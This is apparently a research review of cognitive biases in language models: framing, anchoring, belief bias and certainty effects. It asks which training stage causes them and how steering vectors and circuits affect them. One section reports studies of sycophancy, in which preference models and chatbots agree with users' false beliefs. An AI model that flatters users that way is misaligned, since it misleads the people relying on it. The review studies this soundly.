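Other researchers have found that reasoning does help with framing. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and reported how often each model avoided the biased answer. These are the results for three models of the same size on three of the biases. Representativeness here means judging by stereotypes, such as guessing someone's job from their clothes.

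| | Framing | Anchoring | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (no reasoning training) | 60% | 72% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 87% | 73% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 82% | 78% | 59% |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning clearly reduces only framing bias. The table also shows a sizeable reduction in representativeness bias, but almost none in anchoring for the DeepSeek model.

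Their framing questions may explain the difference. In one, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because an 11% mortality rate is an 89% success rate. A model that writes out this subtraction will not be misled by the wording, but it has no similar calculation for working out how far to discount an anchor.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, also used questions that a model could solve by calculation. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles with stated amounts and probabilities, described as gains or losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost unaffected by the framing. Conversational models, which don't have reasoning training, were affected more than people were.

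Neither group of models chose much like people. Among the best-known models, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42. The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with the choices that maximise expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. The researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from that standard, so the 0.14 figure exaggerates how irrational people are in general.

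Both this study and Kraishan's tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the different framing results probably come from the questions or the scoring. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Kraishan used five management scenarios. Neither set is large enough to show how these models respond to framing in general.

Models that answer without reasoning can show a very strong framing effect in the same direction as humans. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked six models for one-letter answers, without reasoning, to a famous problem about a disease that threatens 600 people and to three similar problems. In the disease problem, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The loss version describes the same safe option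 as 400 people dying for certain. All six models chose the safe option much less often when the problem mentioned losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The gap usually shrank when the models could first read more about the options. With four extra pieces of information, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 60 to 66. Most of the information counted against the gamble, so some models may have chosen the safe option for that reason rather than because they had become less sensitive to framing. Students who read little or none of the information had a gap of 19 points. The topics they saw framed as gains differed from those they saw framed as losses, so the comparison with the models is approximate.

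### Anchoring in newer models

Anchoring is the most consistently human-like bias in Kraishan's results, so it matters whether newer models still have it. Jhang asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number that supposedly came from a random-number generator. The high number was 1.5 times the true value and the low one was the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

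An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the numbers. For a river 1,200 km long, for example, the two numbers are 1,800 and 800. A model that estimates 1,260 and 1,140 has an index of about 0.12.

The small model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, so its estimates almost copied the random numbers. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped its anchoring results from the formal tests. A model that can recall the length of a river doesn't need an anchor to estimate it. Kraishan's scenarios require judgements that a model can't look up or recall, which may be why they produced more anchoring.

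Some recent models follow a number in the prompt when it seems informative. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested how models count errors in a text when the prompt supplies a count that may be wrong. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the supplied number closely, while Gemini 3.1 largely ignored it. Following the number is partly reasonable, because a user who supplies a count may know something about the text, but it is still a mistake if the model could have counted the errors correctly itself.

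First impressions can also affect models that search for information. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions about invented worlds by searching a small set of documents. The first page of results always included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the misleading document first made Claude Opus 5 give the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When these two models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no difference.

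The two models made this mistake in different ways. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the document that supported the right one, but it often didn't open that document when it was limited to three searches or document openings. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document, but still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time when the misleading document came first.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also responded differently in a test of confirmation bias, in which the user began by suggesting a wrong answer and the model was limited to eight searches or openings. Opus 5 was as accurate as it was without the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and its searches were much less likely to find any evidence against the suggestion.

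## Which part of training do the biases come from?

A bias could enter a language model at several points. According to the inheritance argument, it comes from the pretraining text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also attributes biases to the network's architecture and to the people who rate the model's answers in later training. The fine-tuning examples could teach a bias too. Chance may also play a part, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples.

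Different observations would point to each source:

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The same network has different biases after pretraining on different text. |
| Fine-tuning examples | Different networks have similar biases after fine-tuning on the same examples. |
| Human raters | The bias grows during training on raters' preferences, and the raters prefer biased answers. |
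| Architecture | The bias appears whatever the text, and changes when researchers alter the network's design. |
| Chance | The bias changes when researchers repeat the same training with a new random seed, the number that sets the random choices. |

Two finished models from different companies usually differ in all five respects, so comparing them can't separate the sources.

### Models before and after fine-tuning

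In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) compared three families of models before and after fine-tuning. They tested the models for belief bias and two biases in choices (the certainty effect and the decoy effect).

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure thing. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but also prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. These choices are inconsistent, however much someone values each prize. If u(x) is the value of winning x dollars and winning nothing is worth 0, the first choice means that

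0.20 u(4000) > 0.25 u(3000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 u(4000) > u(3000), so the same person should also turn down the certain $3,000.

In the decoy effect, an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone that costs $438 and also has a rating of 60 makes people more likely to buy the $350 one.

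The bias scores work like Kraishan's, except that they measure how much more often a model gives a particular answer when the feature that triggers the bias is present. For belief bias, the baseline is arguments about invented things, such as "all zint are thade". The "valid" column below shows how much more often a model accepted valid arguments when their conclusions were believable. The "invalid" column shows how much more often it rejected invalid arguments when their conclusions were unbelievable.

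| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci), pretrained only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained only | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
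| Mistral 7B Instruct, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose after fine-tuning, though the increase in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The results for the decoy effect were mixed. Flan-T5, for example, almost always chose the more expensive of two products, so a decoy could not make it choose that product more often.

These results suggest that fine-tuning causes the biases, though a score near zero can also mean that a model couldn't process the question. On the decoy questions, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. The researchers therefore gave the pretrained models unrelated questions with answers to demonstrate the format. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the score of its instruction-tuned version, so Mistral could already show that bias before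 fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also found belief bias in Chinchilla and PaLM 2, which had only been pretrained.

Fine-tuning can also weaken biases. The ChatGPT models gave the tempting wrong answers to Hagendorff's puzzles much less often than GPT-3 did. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) compared two versions of Llama-3-8B on simple two-player games. The pretrained version's choices depended mostly on the order in which the prompt listed the actions. The instruction-tuned version had weaker biases on average, but its choices also depended on the kind of behavior the prompt encouraged, which had not affected the pretrained version.

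### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, from Google, on both their own usual instruction data and each other's, to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. OLMo's usual data is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. T5's is Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which produced twelve models.

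They then measured 32 biases in each model. Thirty came from Malberg's benchmark of management scenarios, and the others were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. The 32 scores form a list called a bias vector,

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂),

which places each model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases are close together. If the biases come mainly from fine-tuning, the models tuned on Tulu-2 should form one group and those tuned on Flan another. If they come mainly from pretraining, the OLMo models should form one group and the T5 models the other.

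One measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score. For each model, a is its average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Itzhak and colleagues also calculated it from a more detailed vector with 6,000 scores, one for each bias in each of 200 scenarios. The last column gives the results of a check on six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fine-tuned.

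| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By an algorithm that looks for two groups | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Given the detailed scores for OLMo and T5 but no information about training, the algorithm also separated the models by pretraining, with two exceptions. The pattern was clearest for belief bias on valid arguments, where all six OLMo models scored between −0.31 and −0.06 and all six T5 models scored between 0.06 and 0.11, whichever data they were fine-tuned on.

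The groups still overlap a great deal. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart on the 32 scores than models with the same pretraining. The check on Llama 2 and Mistral is also weaker than it looks, because it used only three models from each family. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a perfect split would happen by chance one time in ten.

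Chance also had a large effect on individual biases. When OLMo was tuned on its own data, its scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three random seeds. Calculated from the published figures for these three models, the standard deviation between seeds averaged about 0.10 across all 32 biases, almost as large as the average bias, which was about 0.11. A bias measured in a single fine-tuned model may therefore be weak evidence about the model's training data.

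The experiment may also understate the influence of fine-tuning. To save computing power, the researchers left the original parameters fixed and trained a smaller set of added ones, a method called LoRA. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models achieved at least 85% of the usual improvement on a test of general knowledge, but not all of their biases came as close to the usual increase. T5's score for belief bias on valid arguments was −0.03 before fine-tuning, about 0.10 after this lighter version, and 0.50 in Google's own Flan-T5. So pretraining may have determined the direction of this bias, but the amount of fine-tuning greatly affected its size.

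This is close to how the researchers explain both studies. They say pretraining gives a model hidden tendencies and fine-tuning brings them out, but they assumed these tendencies rather than measuring them.

### Text or architecture?

Song and colleagues cite the swapping experiment as evidence that models inherit biases from errors in human text. But the experiment points only to the pretraining stage, and OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their text. T5 has 11 billion parameters and OLMo has 7 billion. T5 was trained to fill in missing passages, while OLMo was trained to predict the next token. When T5 processes a question, each word can draw on the words after it, but OLMo processes text only from left to right. Any of these differences could have given the two models different biases. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in size and design, but their developers have not published their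 full training data, so nobody can say how the texts differed.

Architecture is a serious possibility, because models have some biases that people lack. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, which could be an exaggerated human bias. But the models' answers also depended on whether the question was framed as "yes" or "no". People's answers did not, so the models can't have copied that bias from people's judgements.

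The best-understood effect of architecture concerns order. In a transformer, each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. This gives the first token an advantage that grows with each layer, as a simple example with three tokens shows. Suppose each token gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The third token then depends on the original three as follows:

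| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token gains because the second token already contains some of its information, so the third token receives that information by two routes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that under mild conditions the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text says. After t layers, the share of the token in position j is at most

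C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t for j > 1,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, and faster for later positions.

The theorem describes networks that contain only attention layers, which mix information between tokens. Real transformers have other parts, and most also encode position in a way that can favor nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues show that this tendency competes with the one in the theorem. Order bias can therefore favor earlier or later options, which fits GPT-3's preference for the last one. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that when language models had to look up one item in a list of 50, their position bias came largely from uneven attention. Altering the causal mask in earlier layers changed the attention in later ones, which supports the link between the mask and position bias.

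A network trained on flawless text could still give too much weight to some positions in its input. This might contribute to human-like errors that depend on order, such as trusting the first search result, but it doesn't explain why a model would prefer believable conclusions.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether human errors in the text cause the biases, researchers would need to pretrain the same network on two collections of text that differ only in those errors, such as ordinary text and a copy with every bad inference corrected. They would use several seeds for each version, apply the same fine-tuning, and test the models on syllogisms with all nine possible answers. If models copy fallacies from the text, those trained on the corrected version should be much less likely to wrongly conclude that no artist is a chemist. If they make the mistake just as often, it must have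 another cause, such as the architecture or a shortcut learned from valid inferences.

Plausibility is a useful clue even in text without mistakes, so a test of belief bias would need another version in which valid arguments are no more likely than invalid ones to have believable conclusions.

No published study of human fallacies seems to have pretrained the same model on different texts. Itzhak and colleagues considered doing so but called it "costly and unrealistic". It is feasible with small networks, though, and two studies from 2026 come close.

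In Krestnikov's study of false solutions in mathematics, a network trained only on correct solutions to a set of arithmetic problems assigned 99.7% of the probability to correct solutions. When half the training solutions followed a false rule, that share fell to between 51% and 56%, depending on the rule. The network and the problems were the same, so the false solutions caused the drop.

The kind of error also affected the networks' own answers. The largest network in the main group solved 53% of problems after training on a mixture of correct solutions and random errors, but only 36% when the errors came from a consistent false rule. Consistent errors had a similar effect with ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained networks on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France". The networks preferred the true version of new paragraphs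 slightly less than half the time.

These experiments show that consistent errors in text are enough to produce errors in a network. They leave open whether human-like biases can also arise without such errors, because none of the networks was tested for a bias its text did not contain.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied much more realistic text but measured social stereotypes instead of reasoning errors. Its tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two similar sentences, such as one that calls the people of a country lazy and one that calls them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining. Later stages of training changed it only slightly.

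The researchers also measured how closely the words in each sentence were associated in samples of the pretraining text, using

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

The association between two words is positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance. From about 2,000 training steps onward, models tended to favor the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words had the stronger association in the text. This correlation was absent before training began.

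Yahia and colleagues then compared 25 models of the same design, each pretrained on a different mixture of text. The models had broadly similar biases, and changes to the text had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit made the models more neutral about gender on both tests, but moved their race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. In a separate set of ten smaller models, changing only the random seed barely affected the overall scores, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points on one test.

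The link with word associations is good evidence that stereotypes come from text. The comparison of mixtures is harder to interpret, because they probably all contained the same common stereotypes. A stereotype is also easier to pick up than a fallacy. A model can learn it from which words appear together, whereas the fallacy about artists and chemists depends on how two premises are combined.

### What human raters reward

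In reinforcement learning from human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot is then trained on the preference model's scores. If the raters prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the chatbot may learn to give it.

The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that included an explanation usually scored above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred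 the explained correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

This test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each misconception and used the one that another preference model scored highest, and because the raters couldn't look anything up. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human ratings can't have been the only cause.

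More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human judgements. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. It was often largest when the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic.

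The exceptions depended on who was rating and how. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scores from an automated judge instead of human raters. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect.

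A model that learns to please raters doesn't necessarily reason as they do. Sycophancy, which makes a model's answer depend on what the user believes, differs from belief bias, which makes the answer depend on what is plausible. Human ratings might still strengthen belief bias because raters tend to prefer familiar text, which *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) calls "typicality bias". However, that finding comes from research on why chatbots' writing is less varied, not on how chatbots judge arguments.

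## What happens inside a model when belief overrides logic?

Comparing stages of training can show when a bias appears, but not how the plausibility of a conclusion affects the finished network's judgement of an argument. To find out, researchers record the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They can also change those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

### Finding a concept in the activations

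A language model represents each token at every layer as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The late-layer activations at the last token before a "valid" or "invalid" answer contain most of the information the model uses to choose between the two words.

A simple way to find that information is to record the activations for many arguments, average them over the arguments the model calls valid and over those it calls invalid, and subtract:

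v = μ_valid − μ_invalid.

Averaging removes most of what varies from one argument to the next, such as whether it is about dogs or warships. Subtracting the "invalid" average from the "valid" average leaves what differs between the two answers. If each token had only two activations, and the averages were (3, 1) for "valid" and (1, 2) for "invalid", v would be (2, −1).

Researchers can then add v, called a steering vector when used this way, to the activations at the same layer and run the rest of the network as usual. In the example, adding (2, −1) to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), so activations typical of "invalid" become typical of "valid". If the model now answers "valid", its answers depend on this direction. Without this test, researchers couldn't rule out that v is a by-product the model never uses.

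Bertolazzi and colleagues applied this method to ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 pairs of premises and used ten sets of terms, such as pines, evergreens and trees. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones. In a second task, the models judged whether 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true, and the researchers used these answers to make a plausibility vector in the same way. They based both vectors on the models' own answers, right or wrong, to find out what the models treat as valid or true.

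In the late layers, both vectors controlled the answers almost completely. When the researchers added the validity vector where a model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it where the model was going to answer "valid", nearly every answer flipped. The same changes in the early layers flipped hardly any answers.

### Scoring the content effect

The researchers kept 30% of the syllogisms for testing. These are the percentages that two of the models judged correctly:

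| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100.00 | 60.92 | 67.50 | 98.04 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.67 | 93.10 | 86.64 | 100.00 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97.33 | 60.92 | 90.83 | 97.06 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95.31 | 92.50 | 99.10 | 99.90 | 0.014 |

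The content effect in the last column is the average of two differences. One is how much more accurate a model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, and the other is how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, that gives

½ [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348.

A model that judged arguments by plausibility alone would score 1, and one whose judgments didn't depend on plausibility would score 0. A model that rejected every argument would also score 0, so this measure, unlike the one Poddar and colleagues used, doesn't count a general tendency to reject arguments as belief bias.

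All ten models had a positive score when they answered directly, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Very small scores can be due to chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, simulated models with no bias and found that they usually appeared to have a content effect on a small test, because by chance they were more accurate on some groups of arguments than on others. Their formula was different, but the same problem applies here. With 384 test arguments and an accuracy of about 97%, chance would typically move the score by about 0.02 in either direction. The 0.014 in the last row and the 0.017 that an appendix gives for the same model are therefore indistinguishable from zero.

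### Validity and plausibility overlap

To compare the two vectors, Bertolazzi and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0. In the layers where steering worked well, the cosine between the validity and plausibility vectors was between about 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table.

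As controls, the researchers also made vectors for two unrelated judgements: whether a request is harmful or harmless, and whether one term is broader or narrower than another. The second used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms. The cosines between these vectors and the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap doesn't come merely from the vocabulary or from having two possible answers.

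An overlap of this size could directly produce belief bias. If the plausibility and validity vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.6, adding the plausibility vector moves the activations 60% as far in the validity direction as adding the validity vector would. Representing a conclusion as true would then also move the model partway towards classifying the argument as valid.

Steering supports this explanation. The researchers could flip most of a model's validity judgements by applying the plausibility vector, and they could likewise flip judgements about whether statements were true by applying the validity vector. In nine of the ten models, steering at the best layer flipped more than three-quarters of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

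Models with more similar vectors also tended to have a larger content effect. The researchers combined results from all ten models, with and without a chain of thought and with up to three wordings of the question. For a given way of answering, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017), though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101). One wording asked about "logical soundness", which strictly requires true premises, but the models' scores were mostly similar across wordings.

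Part of this relationship may come from how the researchers made the vectors. A biased model labels more arguments valid when their conclusions are plausible, so its "valid" average includes more plausible conclusions. Judging from the published scores, about two-thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid had plausible conclusions, and under two-fifths of those it labeled invalid did. Subtracting the averages would therefore put some plausibility into the validity vector even if the network represented the two concepts separately. But this can't explain most of the overlap. When the model used a chain of thought, about half the arguments in each group had plausible conclusions, yet the two vectors were still similar.

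Both vectors may partly represent approval in general, which is harder to rule out. "Valid" and "true" are both ways of endorsing something, and the vectors work in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its answer. The control tasks don't settle this, because calling a term "broader" endorses nothing, and a harmless request isn't a claim to agree with. A shared direction for approval could still cause belief bias, but we would learn less from it about how the models represent logic.

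### What a chain of thought changes

Writing out the steps in a chain of thought reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. The effect shrank in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which started with the smallest effect and went from 0.063 to 0.064. All ten models were at least 89% accurate with a chain of thought.

However, across the ten models, the cosine between the vectors did not differ significantly between direct answers and answers with a chain of thought (p = 0.625). The plausibility vector could still flip judgements of validity. So a chain of thought seems to work around the overlap without removing it.

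One way this could happen is that the written steps give the model much stronger evidence about validity. Suppose an implausible conclusion pushes a model towards "invalid" with a strength of 2. If the model has only worked out the logic roughly, a valid argument might push it towards "valid" with a strength of 1, and the model will give the wrong answer. If it has just written that the conclusion follows from the premises, the push towards "valid" might be 5, which outweighs the push towards "invalid", still 2.

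The activations of Qwen2.5-32B fit this account. When the model answered directly, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small push can change the answer. After a chain of thought, they formed tighter groups further from it. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the vectors only just before the final answer, so they could not see how the two concepts interact while a model writes its steps. They leave open why a chain of thought helps.

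If this account is right, a model that reasons well may still be biased whenever it answers quickly or its written steps are inconclusive. The steps themselves could also be biased. Qwen2.5-7B still had a content effect of 0.147 when it used a chain of thought.

### Correcting the judgement from inside

Steering can also reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the arguments in the validity task, did the same for all the statements in the plausibility task, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations while the model judged new arguments. The difference vector is the same for every argument, so it contains no information about which ones are valid. It is meant to shift the model from judging facts towards judging arguments.

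Steering reduced the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 but hardly changed accuracy, which rose from 81.62% to 82.21%. Judging by the published figures, steering mostly replaced one set of errors with another. Accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% when belief and logic conflicted, but fell from 99% to about 86% when they agreed.

The result for Qwen3-14B looks far better. Its content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its reported accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. But the accuracy given for the same model with a chain of thought is also 96.70%. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the ten-point gain needs confirmation. The researchers also picked the layer where the correction worked best in each model, which tends to make results look better than they would on new problems.

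In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a different vector by subtracting a model's average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. They tried adding or subtracting different multiples of the vector in eight small models. This helped six of the eight when the models answered without worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B's content effect fell from 5.4 to 1.0 percentage points, and its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.9%.

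These scores are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues, because the formula also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that accepted every argument would have a content effect of 50 points on this measure, even though content did not influence its answers. Some of the largest improvements may therefore come from correcting a tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid" too often.

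The vector did not improve two of the models. Pushing Llama 3.2 3B one way along it made the model more accurate on valid arguments, and pushing the other way made it more accurate on invalid ones, so the researchers chose the direction separately for each argument. They stored the activations for a set of training arguments along with the correct answers. For each new argument, they found the stored arguments with the most similar activations and pushed the model towards the majority answer among them. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points.

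Much of this result comes from the vote, a separate classifier trained on correct answers that decides whether the argument is valid before the model responds. The experiment shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't reflect, but it doesn't show that steering improved the model's reasoning.

The same question arises about an even more successful method. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small extra networks to predict what a model's activations would be if letters replaced the words in an argument, turning "All flowers need water" into "All X need Y". They then blended these predictions into the real activations. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the belief bias, so a fully accurate and unbiased model gets 100%. The average score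 across six models rose from 58% to 97%, compared with 72% for chain of thought.

The steered models were between 4% and 17% more accurate than they were on arguments written with letters, which suggests that the extra networks did more than remove the content. Maraia and colleagues had trained these networks on correct labels to separate valid arguments from invalid ones, and the training and test arguments came from the same 24 logical forms. The networks may have learned which forms are valid and given the models the answer.

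### Side effects and other kinds of argument

Correcting a model's activations could damage abilities unrelated to syllogisms. A common check is perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty from pretraining, so a higher number means worse predictions of ordinary text. Valentino and colleagues found that steering raised perplexity on English text by 2% in Llama 3.2 1B, 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and 9% in Gemma 2 9B. Maraia and colleagues found increases of up to 5% at the strengths they recommend.

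Maraia and colleagues' method did more harm on questions about facts. On a broad test of school and university subjects, it reduced accuracy in areas such as geography and biology. This makes sense because the method suppresses the meanings of words, which a model needs to answer a question about geography. Accuracy also fell, though by less, in formal logic and abstract algebra, where a general improvement in reasoning should have raised it.

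Valentino and colleagues tested their syllogism vectors on two other reasoning tasks. ProntoQA asks for deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model notices when a formally valid inference clashes with the facts. These are the accuracies before and after steering:

| | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
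| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

The gains are small, and Gemma lost ten points on ProntoQA, more than any model gained. Steering seems to correct how models judge syllogisms more than it improves their deduction. Braun (2026) observes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors work on average but not equally well every time.

Transfer between languages was better. Maraia and colleagues trained their extra networks only on English, yet the average score rose from 48% to 86% in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu it rose from 52% to 68%.

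Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't try it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. It may also be less necessary there, since the strongest models that Poddar and colleagues tested had almost no belief bias.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Steering vectors show where validity and plausibility overlap, but not how a network gets from premises to a conclusion. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces those steps in the small model GPT-2 Medium. The researchers gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and checked whether it assigned C a higher probability than B.

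To find the parts responsible, they changed a term in the premises, which disrupted the model's answer. They then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time and saw which parts brought the answer back. Most of the important parts were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The process has three main steps:

1. Some heads favor B, because B followed "A are" the first time.
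2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises, and a head in a middle layer suppresses it.
3. Later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the likeliest next word.

A set of parts that carries out a task like this is called a circuit. Kim and colleagues tested this one by switching off heads, replacing their output with its average. The model did worse without the circuit, and did as well with only the circuit's heads as with all of its heads. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers or "all" with "each", so to this extent the mechanism doesn't depend on content.

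With real words, knowledge of the world interfered. The circuit was still necessary, but it was enough only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." When they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond," other heads also affected the answer.

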